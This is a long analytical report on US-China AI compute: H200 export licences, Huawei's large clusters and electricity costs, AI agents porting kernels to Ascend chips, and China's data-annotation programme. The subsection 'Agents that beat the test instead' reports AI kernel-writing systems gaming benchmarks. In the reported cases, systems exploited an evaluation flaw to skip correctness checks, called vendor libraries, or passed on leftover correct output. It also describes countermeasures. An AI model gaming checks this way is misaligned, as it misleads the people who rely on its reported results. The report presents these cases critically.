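Kress's answer also supports one argument against selling. If other customers are waiting for everything Nvidia can make, each chip sold to China leaves one fewer for them. TSMC makes both the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips, and both need the same kind of memory and packaging. The January rule was meant to prevent a conflict, but it is difficult to check an exporter's promise that nobody in America will wait.

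The stockpile in Hong Kong shows how much compute can be lost this way. It holds 600,000 H200s, with more than half the compute of Colossus 2, and they are not currently being used for research. The same quantity of memory would have been enough for roughly 450,000 of Nvidia's B200s, each of which does about 2.5 times as much computing as an H200. That is an upper estimate of the loss, because Nvidia may have had some of the H200s or their parts left over from earlier years, and because a B200 also needs parts other than memory.

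The other argument is about research labour. This table applies the two methods to the actual numbers, treating every approved chip as an H200:

| H200s | Number | AI researchers, counting tokens | AI agents with experiments, counting money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold by late October (estimate) | about 80,000 | 1.9 million | 7,000 |
| Most that Beijing would reportedly allow | 200,000 | 4.7 million | 18,000 |
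| Waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 14 million | 53,000 |
| Approved by Washington | 900,000 | 21 million | 80,000 |

Even by the cautious method, the chips Washington approved for sale to China could run more AI agents than China has human AI researchers, and the agents could work around the clock. But the chips China has actually received could run only about a seventh as many agents as it has researchers. Running agents would also leave less capacity for training, which is the purpose for which Beijing allowed the chips in.

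The effect on China's total compute is more modest. Chinese developers have compute equal to about 4.4 million H100s, and the H200 does as much arithmetic as the H100. The 80,000 chips sold so far add about 2%. All 900,000 would add 20% and reduce America's lead in accessible compute from about 7:1 to 6:1. They would add less if Epoch AI's estimate already includes the chips in Hong Kong. For inference on long texts, the gain would be nearer 30% because the H200 has faster memory, if the rest of China's chips perform like H100s.

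Opponents were right about what H200s can do, but Beijing's import limits have prevented most of it. Those limits are a weak safeguard, because Chinese officials could release the chips in Hong Kong without Washington's permission if they decided that automated research mattered more than support for Huawei. The United States would then have no quick way to undo the sale. Nvidia earns little from these licences, so Washington would lose little by withdrawing them and would gain some protection in case Beijing changes its mind. China could retaliate, even though it has so far refused the chips.

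Withdrawing the licences wouldn't affect the largest orders. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a list price of over $35 billion. That is almost 15 times what Nvidia earned from Hopper sales to China in the quarter. These cards are weaker than the H200, and Nvidia can sell them under the current rules. But if each had only a quarter of the H200's memory bandwidth, 3 million of them would have as much bandwidth as 750,000 H200s. They would be awkward for training a large model. If Beijing lets them in, though, they might be good enough to run small automated researchers, which need only one or two cards each.

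## Can cheap electricity and bigger clusters make up for weaker chips?

China can partly make up for weak chips by linking more of them together and spending more on electricity. It has enough electricity to do this on a much larger scale than it does today, but not enough chips.

### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei launched the best-known example, the CloudMatrix 384, in 2025. It connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, four of which hold only network switches, according to heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips*. Chips that work on the same model constantly exchange results, so the links between them matter almost as much as the chips. Nvidia's rival system, the GB200 NVL72, fits 72 chips in one rack and connects them with copper cables, which work only over short distances.

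Huawei's system is too big to connect with copper cables alone, so it also relies on optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light and back. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) puts the number of modules at 6,912. Nvidia announced a similar 256-chip system in 2022 but never produced it, because the modules made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

Huawei's 910C does about a third as much arithmetic as one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but Huawei's CloudMatrix has five times as many chips as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack, so it does 1.7 times as much arithmetic in total. The CloudMatrix uses 559 kW and Nvidia's rack uses 145 kW, according to Shilov in *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

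Huawei's next-generation system, the Atlas 950, is built from 64-chip cabinets, which Huawei lists at about 100 kW each. Nvidia's new rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, uses 190 to 230 kW, according to the data-centre site Hashrate Index.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Atlas 950 cabinet | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker and year | Huawei, 2025 | Nvidia, 2025 | Huawei, 2026 | Nvidia, 2026 |
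| Chips | 384 | 72 | 64 | 72 |
| Arithmetic at 16 bits (10^15 operations a second) | 300 | 180 | 31 | 288 |
| The same, per chip | 0.78 | 2.5 | 0.49 | 4.0 |
| Memory (TB) | 49 | 14 | 6 | 21 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB a second) | 1,230 | 580 | 256 | 1,580 |
| Power (kW) | 559 | 145 | about 100 | 190–230 |
| Arithmetic per kW | 0.54 | 1.24 | 0.31 | 1.3–1.5 |
| Memory bandwidth per kW | 2.2 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 6.9–8.3 |

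In 2025 Nvidia's system did 2.3 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per kilowatt as Huawei's. With the 2026 systems, Nvidia's lead is four- to fivefold. It is about tenfold for 8-bit arithmetic, which many models now use, but only about threefold for memory bandwidth, which usually limits how fast a model generates text.

The Atlas 950 even does less 16-bit arithmetic per kilowatt than the CloudMatrix. Huawei may be quoting the cabinet's maximum power rather than its typical use, but the Atlas 950's chips are also smaller than the CloudMatrix's. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them so that fewer would be defective.

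### Smaller pods than planned

Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said China could overcome the limits of its chipmaking "only by relying on super nodes and clusters", according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026* (2026). Supernodes, or pods, are groups of chips on one very fast network. Other Chinese companies are building large clusters too. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reports that Sugon showed one for 100,000 chips in July.

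But Huawei's pods have turned out smaller than it first announced. In 2025 it promised an Atlas 950 pod with 8,192 chips, but its product page now lists a maximum of 1,024. It planned 15,488 chips for the Atlas 960, but the version it presented in September 2026 has 4,096. Huawei may have found the larger networks too hard to build, or its customers may not have wanted them.

The 960 chip is ahead of schedule. One version is due in early 2027, and Huawei says a full pod will do 8 × 10^18 8-bit operations a second, as much as it had promised from twice as many 950s. The pod also has new optical units that sit closer to the chips. *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (TechNode, 2026) says that 5,500 of them replace 40,000 older modules and save more than 550 kW. The saving is about 130 watts a chip, nearly a tenth of what each chip in Huawei's current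 systems uses. *华为在2026全联接大会发布昇腾960超节点，采用NPO技术* (杨, 2026) puts the number of older modules at 48,000, which fits the stated capacity of the new units better.

### The electricity bill

The extra electricity a CloudMatrix uses is cheap compared with the chips. Matching its arithmetic would take 1.7 GB200 racks, which would use 242 kW, or 317 kW less than the CloudMatrix. Over a year of constant use, that difference comes to 2.8 million kilowatt-hours.

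The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. The subsidies lowered the price to about 0.4 yuan (5.6 US cents) a kilowatt-hour, while American industry paid about 9 cents. At these prices, the extra electricity costs $156,000 a year in China and would cost $250,000 in the United States, excluding cooling.

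A CloudMatrix costs $8.2 million, according to Lockwood, whose website collects specifications of AI hardware. Spread over five years, that is $1.6 million a year, about ten times the cost of the extra electricity. China's lower electricity prices also offset much of that extra cost. A CloudMatrix in Inner Mongolia would cost only about $84,000 a year more to power than 1.7 Nvidia racks in America.

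Matching the newest systems costs more. Matching one Vera Rubin rack at 8-bit precision takes about 21 Atlas cabinets, with 1,370 chips in total. The cabinets use 2.1 MW, compared with 0.2 MW for the rack. The extra power would cost about $950,000 a year at the subsidised Chinese price, but the chips alone would cost $27 million at the $20,000 each that Epoch AI assumes.

### Power in the two countries

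China uses about twice as much electricity as the United States, but its data centres use a smaller share of it. Chinese data centres used an estimated 140 terawatt-hours in 2024, while American ones used 184 to 231, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Patel and colleagues say that since 2011 China has added generating capacity equal to that of the whole American grid.

In 2025, China added over 430 GW of wind and solar capacity. The United States added a little over 50 GW of capacity of all kinds, much of it solar panels and batteries. Wind turbines and solar panels usually produce far less than their full capacity. If China's new ones average 16% of theirs, they supply about 69 GW, or 600 TWh a year. That's roughly three times what all American data centres used in 2024, though most of China's new supply will go to factories, homes and electric cars.

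Since 2022 the Chinese government has also steered data centres towards western provinces, where power is cheap but most of the companies that would use them are far away. Reuters reported in July 2025 that many of the data centres were running at only 20% to 30% of capacity. The government is trying to pool this spare capacity in a national network, but older chips at scattered sites are hard to combine.

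Automated researchers could use some of the capacity in remote data centres, provided the chips there can run a good model. Remote data centres suit this work better than they suit chatbots because a slow connection matters less. A person chatting with a model notices the delay, but an agent that works on its own for eight hours loses almost nothing if each message takes an extra twentieth of a second.

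American companies have the opposite problem. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2025 that the company had chips it couldn't plug in. In December PJM, which runs the largest American grid, fell 6.6 GW short of the capacity it needed to meet its reliability target for the year from June 2027, largely because of data centres. New American power plants typically start running around five years after their developers apply for a grid connection. Some companies avoid the wait by burning gas on site.

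Local opposition may also slow construction. IFP mentions a recent proposal to ban new AI data centres, and wants Congress to make sure that companies can build them and get enough electricity. Despite these problems, the American share of the world's AI compute is still rising.

### Too few chips to plug in

The AI Futures Project calls the need for energy "downstream" of the need for chips, and DeepSeek's plans in Inner Mongolia fit that description. The company is building a gigawatt-scale data centre there and wants at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs for it, according to 凤凰网's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026). At 1.6 kW each, these chips would use about 250 MW, a quarter of the site's planned power. But Huawei may need more than a year to deliver them, because it is short of high-end memory and has other customers.

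Huawei is also selling some of this scarce compute abroad. It opened an Ascend 950 cloud service to overseas customers on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). The first 950DT cluster also serves foreign customers, and it cost about $150 million (ServerNews, *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT*, 2026). At $20,000 a chip, the cluster has at most 7,500 chips, so these exports have barely reduced the supply for Chinese labs.

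Chips would limit China much more than power if it tried to match Colossus 2, the largest American site. It would need 2.2 million Huawei 950DTs, each of which does half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100. They would use 3.4 GW, about 5% of what the wind and solar plants China built in 2025 supply. The electricity would cost $1.7 billion a year and the chips $44 billion. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make only about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, and at that rate making enough would take seven years.

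Building bigger clusters of weaker chips also uses more memory and silicon wafer, both of which limit chip production. The CloudMatrix has 3.6 times the memory of Nvidia's rack but 1.7 times the arithmetic, so it needs about twice as much memory for the same work. The AI Futures Project estimates that it also needs about twice the wafer area. Huawei can't substitute electricity for memory or wafer. It could pair each chip with less memory, but the chip would then hold smaller models or fewer streams of text.

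That penalty is growing. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's chips to do nine times as much arithmetic as Huawei's for each gigabyte of memory by 2028, up from nearly three times in 2026.

### What large clusters lose

Doubling the number of chips doesn't double the speed of a training run. Suppose each step of a run takes 8 seconds of arithmetic and 2 seconds of communication, and the two can't happen at the same time. With twice as many chips, the arithmetic takes 4 seconds. If communication still takes 2, the step takes 6 seconds instead of 10, so the run is only about 1.7 times as fast. With four times as many chips, it is 2.5 times as fast. Engineers can hide part of the communication behind the arithmetic, but that gets harder as each chip has less arithmetic to do.

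Nvidia tries to keep most communication between chips inside one rack, where each chip can send 900 GB a second to any other. Between racks, the speed drops to 100 GB a second. Huawei's large pods let more chips communicate before the speed drops, but the CloudMatrix's links carry only 400 GB a second, less than half of Nvidia's speed within a rack.

The larger Atlas design has faster links, but Epoch AI says their speed of 1,000 GB a second is only how fast a chip can send data into the shared network. Data for a distant chip may have to pass through several switches and wait behind other traffic. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how much this slows the system down.

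Failures also become more frequent as a cluster grows. In 2024 Meta described training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every three hours. That is about one for every 2,100 days of work by a single chip, so:

days between interruptions ≈ 2,100 ÷ number of chips

A cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure every 30 minutes. If restarting and repeating lost work took 10 minutes each time, the lab would lose a third of its time, compared with about 5% on Meta's cluster. A lab using 950DTs needs twice as many chips as one using H100s, so it would have twice as many failures if the chips were equally reliable.

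Huawei says its new 960 pod will be available 99.8% of the time. A cluster of about 100,000 chips would need 25 pods. If they failed independently, all 25 would be working at once about 95% of the time. Failures would then be a much smaller problem than Meta's record suggests, but the 99.8% is Huawei's own figure for a product that isn't yet on sale.

### Training, experiments and inference

These problems affect large training runs most, because thousands of chips have to finish each step together and one failure can stop them all. That is probably one reason DeepSeek doesn't plan to train models on its 160,000 950DTs, even though Huawei designed the chip partly for training. Immature software is probably another reason.

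Separate experiments lose far less time to failures. If a lab divides 100,000 chips into 1,000 experiments of 100 chips each, each experiment has a failure about every 21 days. If each failure stops work for 10 minutes, the lab loses about 0.03% of its time, compared with a third for a single run on all the chips. Separate experiments also need to send little data over long distances. But an experiment that has to run at nearly full scale has the same problems as a training run.

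Inference also suits large numbers of weak chips, since each copy of a model needs only a few. Big pods may even help with mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek's V3 has 256 experts in a layer, and a CloudMatrix has enough chips to give each expert its own chip. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei claimed in a paper that its software ran DeepSeek's R1 more efficiently on a CloudMatrix than comparable software did on Nvidia's chips. But Huawei measured efficiency as tokens per unit of theoretical computing capacity, and its chips need more than twice as much electricity per unit as Nvidia's.

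Automated research consists mostly of experiments and inference, so it suits Huawei's clusters better than frontier training does. DeepSeek's 160,000 chips could run about 3 million automated researchers if we count only tokens, or about 7,000 if we also count the compute for experiments. These are rough estimates from the two methods used earlier for the H200. Each of the 7,000 would use around $17,000 of electricity a year, far less than a junior DeepSeek researcher earns, but would also need about 22 chips, which cost $440,000.

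CSIS, a Washington think tank, thinks China can gather enough chips to match the largest American clusters for now. Its paper *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China will no longer be able to do this when a single training run needs millions of chips, which CSIS expects by 2030. Evidence from 2026 makes that less certain, because Huawei's Horinger campus could already handle a final training run as large as those for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. If final runs stay that small, China's main disadvantage will be that it can run fewer experiments and agents, which depends more on its total supply of chips than on the size of its biggest cluster.

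### When power would decide

A shortage of power would hold America back if its companies received chips faster than they could connect them. The roughly 6 million chips that Nvidia is making in 2026 each use 2 to 3 kW when installed in a full rack, or 12 to 18 GW in total. If 78% of them go to the United States, matching its share of new AI compute in early 2026, they will use 80 to 120 TWh a year, roughly half of what all American data centres used in 2024. A few more years of growth at that pace could well push demand beyond what the grid can supply.

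Even then, the shortage would have to be severe to cancel the American lead. If a third of American chips had no power, a 7 to 1 lead in accessible compute would fall to 4.7 to 1. Companies would switch off their oldest chips first and use the power for newer ones. Nvidia says a 100 MW site can hold 40,000 Rubin chips, which together do 7 × 10^20 8-bit operations a second. By Huawei's figures, 100 MW of Atlas cabinets would do about a twelfth of that. A power shortage therefore makes the most efficient chips more valuable, and export controls keep those chips out of China.

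In China, electricity would become decisive if chip production rose sharply. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced production lines for them. Each chip uses two dies, so 20 million dies would be enough for 10 million chips, if Huawei could get enough memory. Those chips could do as much arithmetic as 5 million H100s, which is more than all the compute Chinese developers have now.

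Running those 10 million chips would take about 16 GW, less than a quarter of what China's 2025 wind and solar plants supply. Few other countries could find that much power so quickly. To match Nvidia's output for 2026, however, Huawei would have to make about 46 million 950DTs. They would use 72 GW, slightly more than those plants supply, so electricity would become a constraint in China too.

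## Can AI free Chinese chips from Nvidia's software?

AI models can already write software for Chinese chips and speed up their existing software, which gets more work out of each chip. But so far AI has done this mainly for small pieces of code, and human engineers seem to have done most of the work of making whole models run well.

### Why a good chip can run a model slowly

A chip's specifications give its maximum performance, but poorly fitted software can waste most of it. In *SLAI T-Rex*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) used publicly available software to further train DeepSeek's V4 Pro on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which reached about 12% of their theoretical maximum arithmetic speed.

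Engineers usually describe a model in PyTorch, a framework that lets them call for an operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, without saying which chip will do it. Several layers of software then turn the description into instructions for a particular chip. On Nvidia's chips, most of these layers belong to CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and Huawei's counterpart is CANN.

| Layer | What it does | Nvidia | Huawei |
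|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Lets engineers describe the model | PyTorch, with built-in support | PyTorch with an adapter, or Huawei's own MindSpore |
| Compiler | Combines and reorders operations | PyTorch's compiler, which produces code for CUDA | CANN's compiler |
| Libraries | Supply ready-made kernels and handle communication between chips | CUDA libraries such as cuBLAS and NCCL | CANN's libraries |
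| Kernel language | Lets engineers write new kernels | CUDA C++ | Ascend C |

Kernels are small programs that each carry out a basic operation on one type of chip. They are often slow because they move data unnecessarily. Suppose a model has to convert a long list of numbers to another format, add 1 to each and then double them. If a separate kernel does each step, the chip reads the list from memory and writes it back three times. A single kernel that does all three steps reads and writes the list only once, so it can be about three times as fast.

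Li and colleagues counted 206,503 kernel runs in one training step, and 58% of them finished in under 20 microseconds. One operation in DeepSeek's sparse attention took 17% of the total computing time, more than any other operation. The chip spent most of that time fetching and rearranging data, while its arithmetic units were largely idle.

CANN mainly lacks fast kernels for new model designs. Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, more than ten years before Huawei released CANN, and developers all over the world have published CUDA kernels since. A new kind of attention often comes with a CUDA kernel. On an Ascend chip, either somebody has to write a kernel for it or the framework has to build the operation from many small standard kernels, which is slow. In the Huawei paper *CANN Bench* (2026), Gao, Pan and colleagues say that new designs and number formats are arriving faster than people can write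 kernels by hand. This is a problem for Huawei because, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026), its goal is for Ascend chips to run every AI model.

Other Chinese chip designers have their own software, so a kernel written for an Ascend chip won't run on a Cambricon one. Moore Threads imitates CUDA closely enough that much existing code needs few changes. But programmers tuned that code for Nvidia's chips, so it may run slowly on others.

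### How AI ports a kernel

To move a kernel from an Nvidia chip to an Ascend, an AI agent works in a loop:

1. It reads the CUDA kernel and works out what the code calculates.
2. It writes an Ascend C kernel that should do the same, compiles it and fixes any errors the compiler reports.
3. It runs the new kernel and compares the output with the original's. Small differences are normal because chips round numbers differently. For one common 16-bit format, CANN Bench accepts an average error of about 0.1%.
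4. It measures the kernel's speed and looks at which parts of the chip were busy.
5. It decides what to change and goes back to step 2.

AuraKernel, the agent that Li and colleagues built, accepts a new version only if it is at least 2% faster than the best so far, since a smaller difference could be noise. When a series of changes doesn't produce a faster version, the agent returns to an earlier one and tries something else. AuraKernel starts from a working Ascend kernel and other systems from a PyTorch description, but steps 2 to 5 are much the same.

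This work suits AI because a computer can grade the code from every attempt, and developers can use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues describe a system called AscendKernelGen that was trained this way and on worked examples of reasoning. The share of medium-difficulty tasks for which at least one of ten attempts compiled rose from 0% to 95.5%.

Models struggle to write this kind of code because they have seen so little of it. Even CUDA made up only about 0.07% of The Stack, a large public collection of code for training models, according to an earlier paper quoted in *AutoSci* (2026). There is surely much less Ascend C. In *AscendCraft*, Wen, Shao and colleagues (2026) found that models asked to write Ascend C directly rarely got it right, which they blame on scarce public examples and thin documentation.

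The language is also hard to use, because a programmer has to decide how to split the data, which of the chip's several memories each piece goes into, and when each part of the chip does its work. Half of the program runs on an ordinary processor next to the AI chip, and a change to one half can break the other.

### Correct kernels and fast ones

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) set the standard for later experiments. It tests whether models can turn 250 pieces of PyTorch code into faster kernels for Nvidia's chips. Its measure, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the new kernel is correct and more than p times as fast as the PyTorch baseline. If 8 out of 10 kernels are correct, and 5 of those 8 are faster than PyTorch, including 1 that is more than twice as fast, then fast_1 is 50% and fast_2 is 10%.

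The best models of early 2025 matched PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks. With feedback, DeepSeek's R1 went from 36% to 72% on the middle of three difficulty levels when it could revise its kernels over ten rounds.

Later that year, *MultiKernelBench* (Wen, Zhang et al., 2025) tested seven models on 285 tasks across chips from Nvidia, Huawei and Google. Results varied substantially by platform. Prompts tailored to the category of operation made a clear difference on Ascend.

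By 2026 AI systems could write correct Ascend kernels fairly often, but making them fast was harder:

| System | What it measured on Ascend chips | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoKernel | Share of kernels that were correct | From 11% to 83% | Gao and colleagues |
| AscendCraft | Share of kernels at least as fast as PyTorch | 46.2% | Wen, Shao and colleagues |
| AscendOptimizer | Average speed-up on 127 existing kernels | 1.19 times | Gao and colleagues |

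AscendCraft's 46.2% is less impressive than it looks, because the comparison was with PyTorch's "eager" mode, which runs operations one at a time instead of combining them. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) reports that on Nvidia's chips, models can beat eager mode on operations limited by memory, but rarely beat PyTorch's automatic compiler on operations limited by arithmetic.

The newest test, *AscendGYM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026), is tougher because agents start with kernels that already work. The agents had to make 17 kernels from real AI workloads run faster on a 910C, and each agent could submit up to 80 versions of a kernel. About 70% of the combinations of model and coding tool achieved an average speed-up of less than 1.2 times.

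The best results were much higher. GPT-5.6 averaged a speed-up of about 1.69 times with OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Opus 5 did better still with Claude Code, more than doubling the speed of seven kernels. GPT-5.6 produced correct versions of all 17 kernels with both tools, but its average speed-up with Claude Code was only 1.05 times. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, using Codex, produced correct versions of only 10. A Chinese lab that wants to stop using Nvidia's software may therefore do best with an American model, at least for now.

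These were the easiest of the benchmark's 48 kernels. But most of them came from Huawei's own libraries, so they probably left less room for improvement than first drafts would, and stronger models have come out since.

Compute is not much of an obstacle. Opus 5 used about 82 million tokens per kernel, so a thousand kernels would take 82 billion. That is under 1% of what Chan and colleagues estimate OpenAI can generate in a day, and many of those tokens are probably input tokens, which take less compute than output tokens.

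### Agents that beat the test instead

Some reported speed-ups have been fake. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI said its new system made CUDA kernels 10 to 100 times faster. Outsiders soon found that one of the featured kernels was slower than the original. Sakana admitted that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases.

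Gao and colleagues describe two other tricks from KernelBench. Some submissions called Nvidia's library instead of doing the calculation in a new kernel. Others did nothing and passed because the memory set aside for their output still held the correct answer from the reference run.

CANN Bench tries to block such tricks. It uses hidden test inputs, runs each operation in a fresh process, and gives no credit for speed unless the submitted kernel did the work on the chip. It also calculates the shortest time the hardware could take and flags anything faster for review. AuraKernel and AscendGYM also keep their agents from changing the tests, which is a reason to trust their more modest numbers.

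### From one kernel to a whole training system

A faster kernel speeds up a model only in proportion to the kernel's share of the model's computing time. One of the AscendGYM kernels takes 8.8% of the computing time in a small Qwen model, so doubling that kernel's speed would make the model less than 5% faster.

Li and colleagues worked on the whole system and raised the share of the 910C's theoretical arithmetic speed that V4 Pro's training used from 12% to 34%, so training ran 2.9 times as fast. AuraKernel was responsible for only part of this speedup. It made DeepSeek's sparse-attention kernels 1.09 to 1.24 times as fast, which saved only around 2% of each training step, because those kernels took about a quarter of the computing time and computing took a bit under half of the total. The agent did better on 14 smaller kernels, which became 2.06 times as fast on average. One ran 11.9 times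 as fast, because the original processed its data in a slow loop that left much of the chip idle.

Communication between chips took up 52% of the total time, so the team changed how it divided the model among the chips and had them calculate while they waited for data. It also merged chains of small kernels. Li and colleagues describe this work separately from the agent's. One merged chain ran 8.9 times as fast as before, and seven such changes together cut 6.7 seconds from the roughly 40 seconds of computing in each step.

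At 34%, there isn't much left to gain. Huawei reported 30% for its Pangu Ultra MoE model, which it trained on about 6,000 Ascend processors in 2025. Meta got 38% to 43% from its H100s when it trained Llama 3, which has a simpler design than V4. If Ascends went from 34% to 43% on V4, training would be 1.3 times as fast.

### Chinese models on Chinese chips

Training a leading model from scratch has been the hardest task for Chinese chips. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips and failed, even though Huawei sent a team of engineers to help. The reported causes were instability, slow connections between chips and inferior software. DeepSeek returned to Nvidia chips for training and planned to use Huawei's for inference.

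Successes since then have been smaller or partial. Zhipu said it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator it released in January 2026, entirely on Ascends. Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek's finished V4 Pro extra training on planning and scheduling problems. According to American officials, DeepSeek originally trained V4 on Nvidia chips, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

Chinese chips have done much better at serving models, and DeepSeek has put a lot of work into that. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company used TileLang, a language that is easier to write kernels in than CUDA. By 1 October, DeepSeek and Huawei had released Ascend support for TileLang, along with libraries for computing and communication. Uko (2026) notes in *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools* that these build on Huawei's CANN software, so they make it easier to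 use but don't replace it.

On 20 October DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software behind its own AI services, with support for both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips*, 2026). On 1 December it added the code that runs V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips and published figures from two hours of real traffic. Requests averaged 98,000 tokens of input. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, after which each stream produced about 138 tokens a second (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026).

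The short wait was possible because DeepSeek had already processed and stored most of the input. If V4.1 Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token, as V4 Flash does, one 950DT would need at least 2.5 seconds to read 98,000 new tokens. But the writing speed is high enough that an automated researcher could write 500,000 tokens, the earlier estimate for a working day, in about an hour.

DeepSeek's revenue figures suggest that its Ascend software is now about as efficient as its Nvidia software. Each Ascend card brings in 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. In October, DeepSeek had reported $38 an hour for each GPU, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer* (2026). That is 2.2 times as much as the Ascend earns, roughly in line with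 the GPU's twofold advantage in memory bandwidth if it was an Nvidia Blackwell. The comparison is rough, since the two figures may involve different models and traffic, and DeepSeek supplied both.

Few companies have engineers as good as DeepSeek's, but others can now copy its code. Liu Dingding, an industry analyst, told Chu that smaller teams no longer need to start from scratch. Small models already move between Chinese chips quite easily. SenseTime says more than ten Chinese chipmakers supported its SenseNova Loop-9B on the day it came out, though we can't tell from this how fast the model ran on each company's chips.

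### More work per chip, but no more chips

Suppose a third of China's compute consists of Chinese chips, and poor software halves what those chips can do. China then loses a sixth of its compute, and America's lead grows from 7 to 1 on paper to 8.4 to 1 in practice. Perfect software would bring the lead back to 7 to 1, which is a useful gain, but China would still need seven times as many chips to catch up. American labs can also use the same methods to speed up their own kernels, which would cancel part of China's gain.

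Software would matter more if Washington cut off China's access to rented and smuggled Nvidia chips, because Chinese chips would then make up a larger share of China's remaining compute.

Porting software to Chinese chips weakens the argument that selling Nvidia chips to China keeps it dependent. According to Chu, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants Chinese developers to keep building on American technology. That could keep them dependent partly because code written for CUDA is hard to move to other chips. DeepSeek has already done that work for inference and released the result for free, and AI should make the next move easier. Chinese labs still depend on Nvidia because good Chinese chips are scarce and training large models on the ones they have is difficult.

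Easier porting could also make Beijing more willing to let in Nvidia's chips. One reason to keep them out is to make Chinese companies write software for Huawei's. If AI can write most of that software, Beijing could let in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong without setting Huawei back as much.

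## What does China's data-annotation workforce contribute?

About 140,000 people in seven Chinese cities work in data annotation, which means labelling, writing, correcting or grading the data that models learn from. That is 2.7 times the number of active AI researchers in the country. Most of these workers can't supply the expert data that frontier models now need, and they do little to make up for China's shortage of chips. They could matter much more for robots, factories and government.

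### The programme

In May 2024 the National Data Administration, the agency in charge of China's data policy, picked Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei, Changsha, Haikou, Baoding and Datong to build data-annotation bases. A base can span a whole city. Changsha has one general base and seven specialised ones for fields such as video, maps and health care, according to *观潮的螃蟹丨AI“养料”，长沙造* (吴, 2026).

The main national policy is NDRC's *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission and Other Ministries* (2025), which four government bodies signed in December 2024. They want the industry to grow by more than 20% a year until 2027. Annotation companies can get extra tax deductions for research spending, tax breaks for high-tech firms, and local vouchers for data, algorithms and compute. The four bodies also try to create demand by adding annotation to government procurement and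 pushing state-owned companies to develop their data. They promise workers occupational standards, skill certificates and training with colleges.

Cities add their own subsidies, listed in *数据标注产业发展研究报告* (2025) by the state research institute 中国信息通信研究院. Haikou's draft policy of July 2024 offered companies with at least 200 seats 10,000 yuan per seat a year for up to two years, plus 2,000 yuan per seat a year towards rent for three years. A 200-seat company could get up to 5.2 million yuan in total, or about $740,000. Baoding offers rent subsidies and tax relief, and subsidises annotators' training.

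In August 2026 the agency added 32 cities to its data-labeling pilots, for a total of 39. The new pilots cover manufacturing, health care, transport and "embodied AI" (AI that controls robots), according to MLex's *China to expand data-labeling pilots to 32 more cities* (2026). One of the new cities is Xinyu, a steel and lithium city in Jiangxi, where more than 40 annotation and data companies provide about 5,000 jobs, according to 凤凰网's *全省唯一！新余入选国家第二批数据标注先行先试城市* (2026).

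Officials had already seen the risk of building too much. In April, the National Data Administration told local governments in a draft of its *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026) not to follow the trend blindly or duplicate each other's low-level projects. At a meeting in October, the agency told the 39 cities to survey which datasets companies need and to judge their work by how well the data performs in use (钛媒体's *国家数据局召开数据标注先行先试工作座谈会*). If officials were still trying to find out what companies need more than two years after the bases started, supply has probably exceeded demand in some places.

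### How much the official figures tell us

The national totals come from 高 (2025), *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*, and Xinhua (2026), *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets*. A petabyte (PB) is 1,000 terabytes (TB).

| Date | Data annotated in the seven cities | Annotators there | "High-quality" datasets nationwide | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 17 PB | 58,000 | – | 中国信息通信研究院 |
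| End of 2025 | over 85 PB | – | over 100,000 | 高 |
| June 2026 | over 119 PB | 140,000 | 120,000 | Xinhua |

The volume of annotated data is a poor measure of its value. The 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3 would take up roughly 60 TB as plain text. The seven cities have annotated about 2,000 times that volume, most of which must be images, video and sensor recordings. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on only about 800,000 examples, which would total 16 GB if each took 20 kilobytes.

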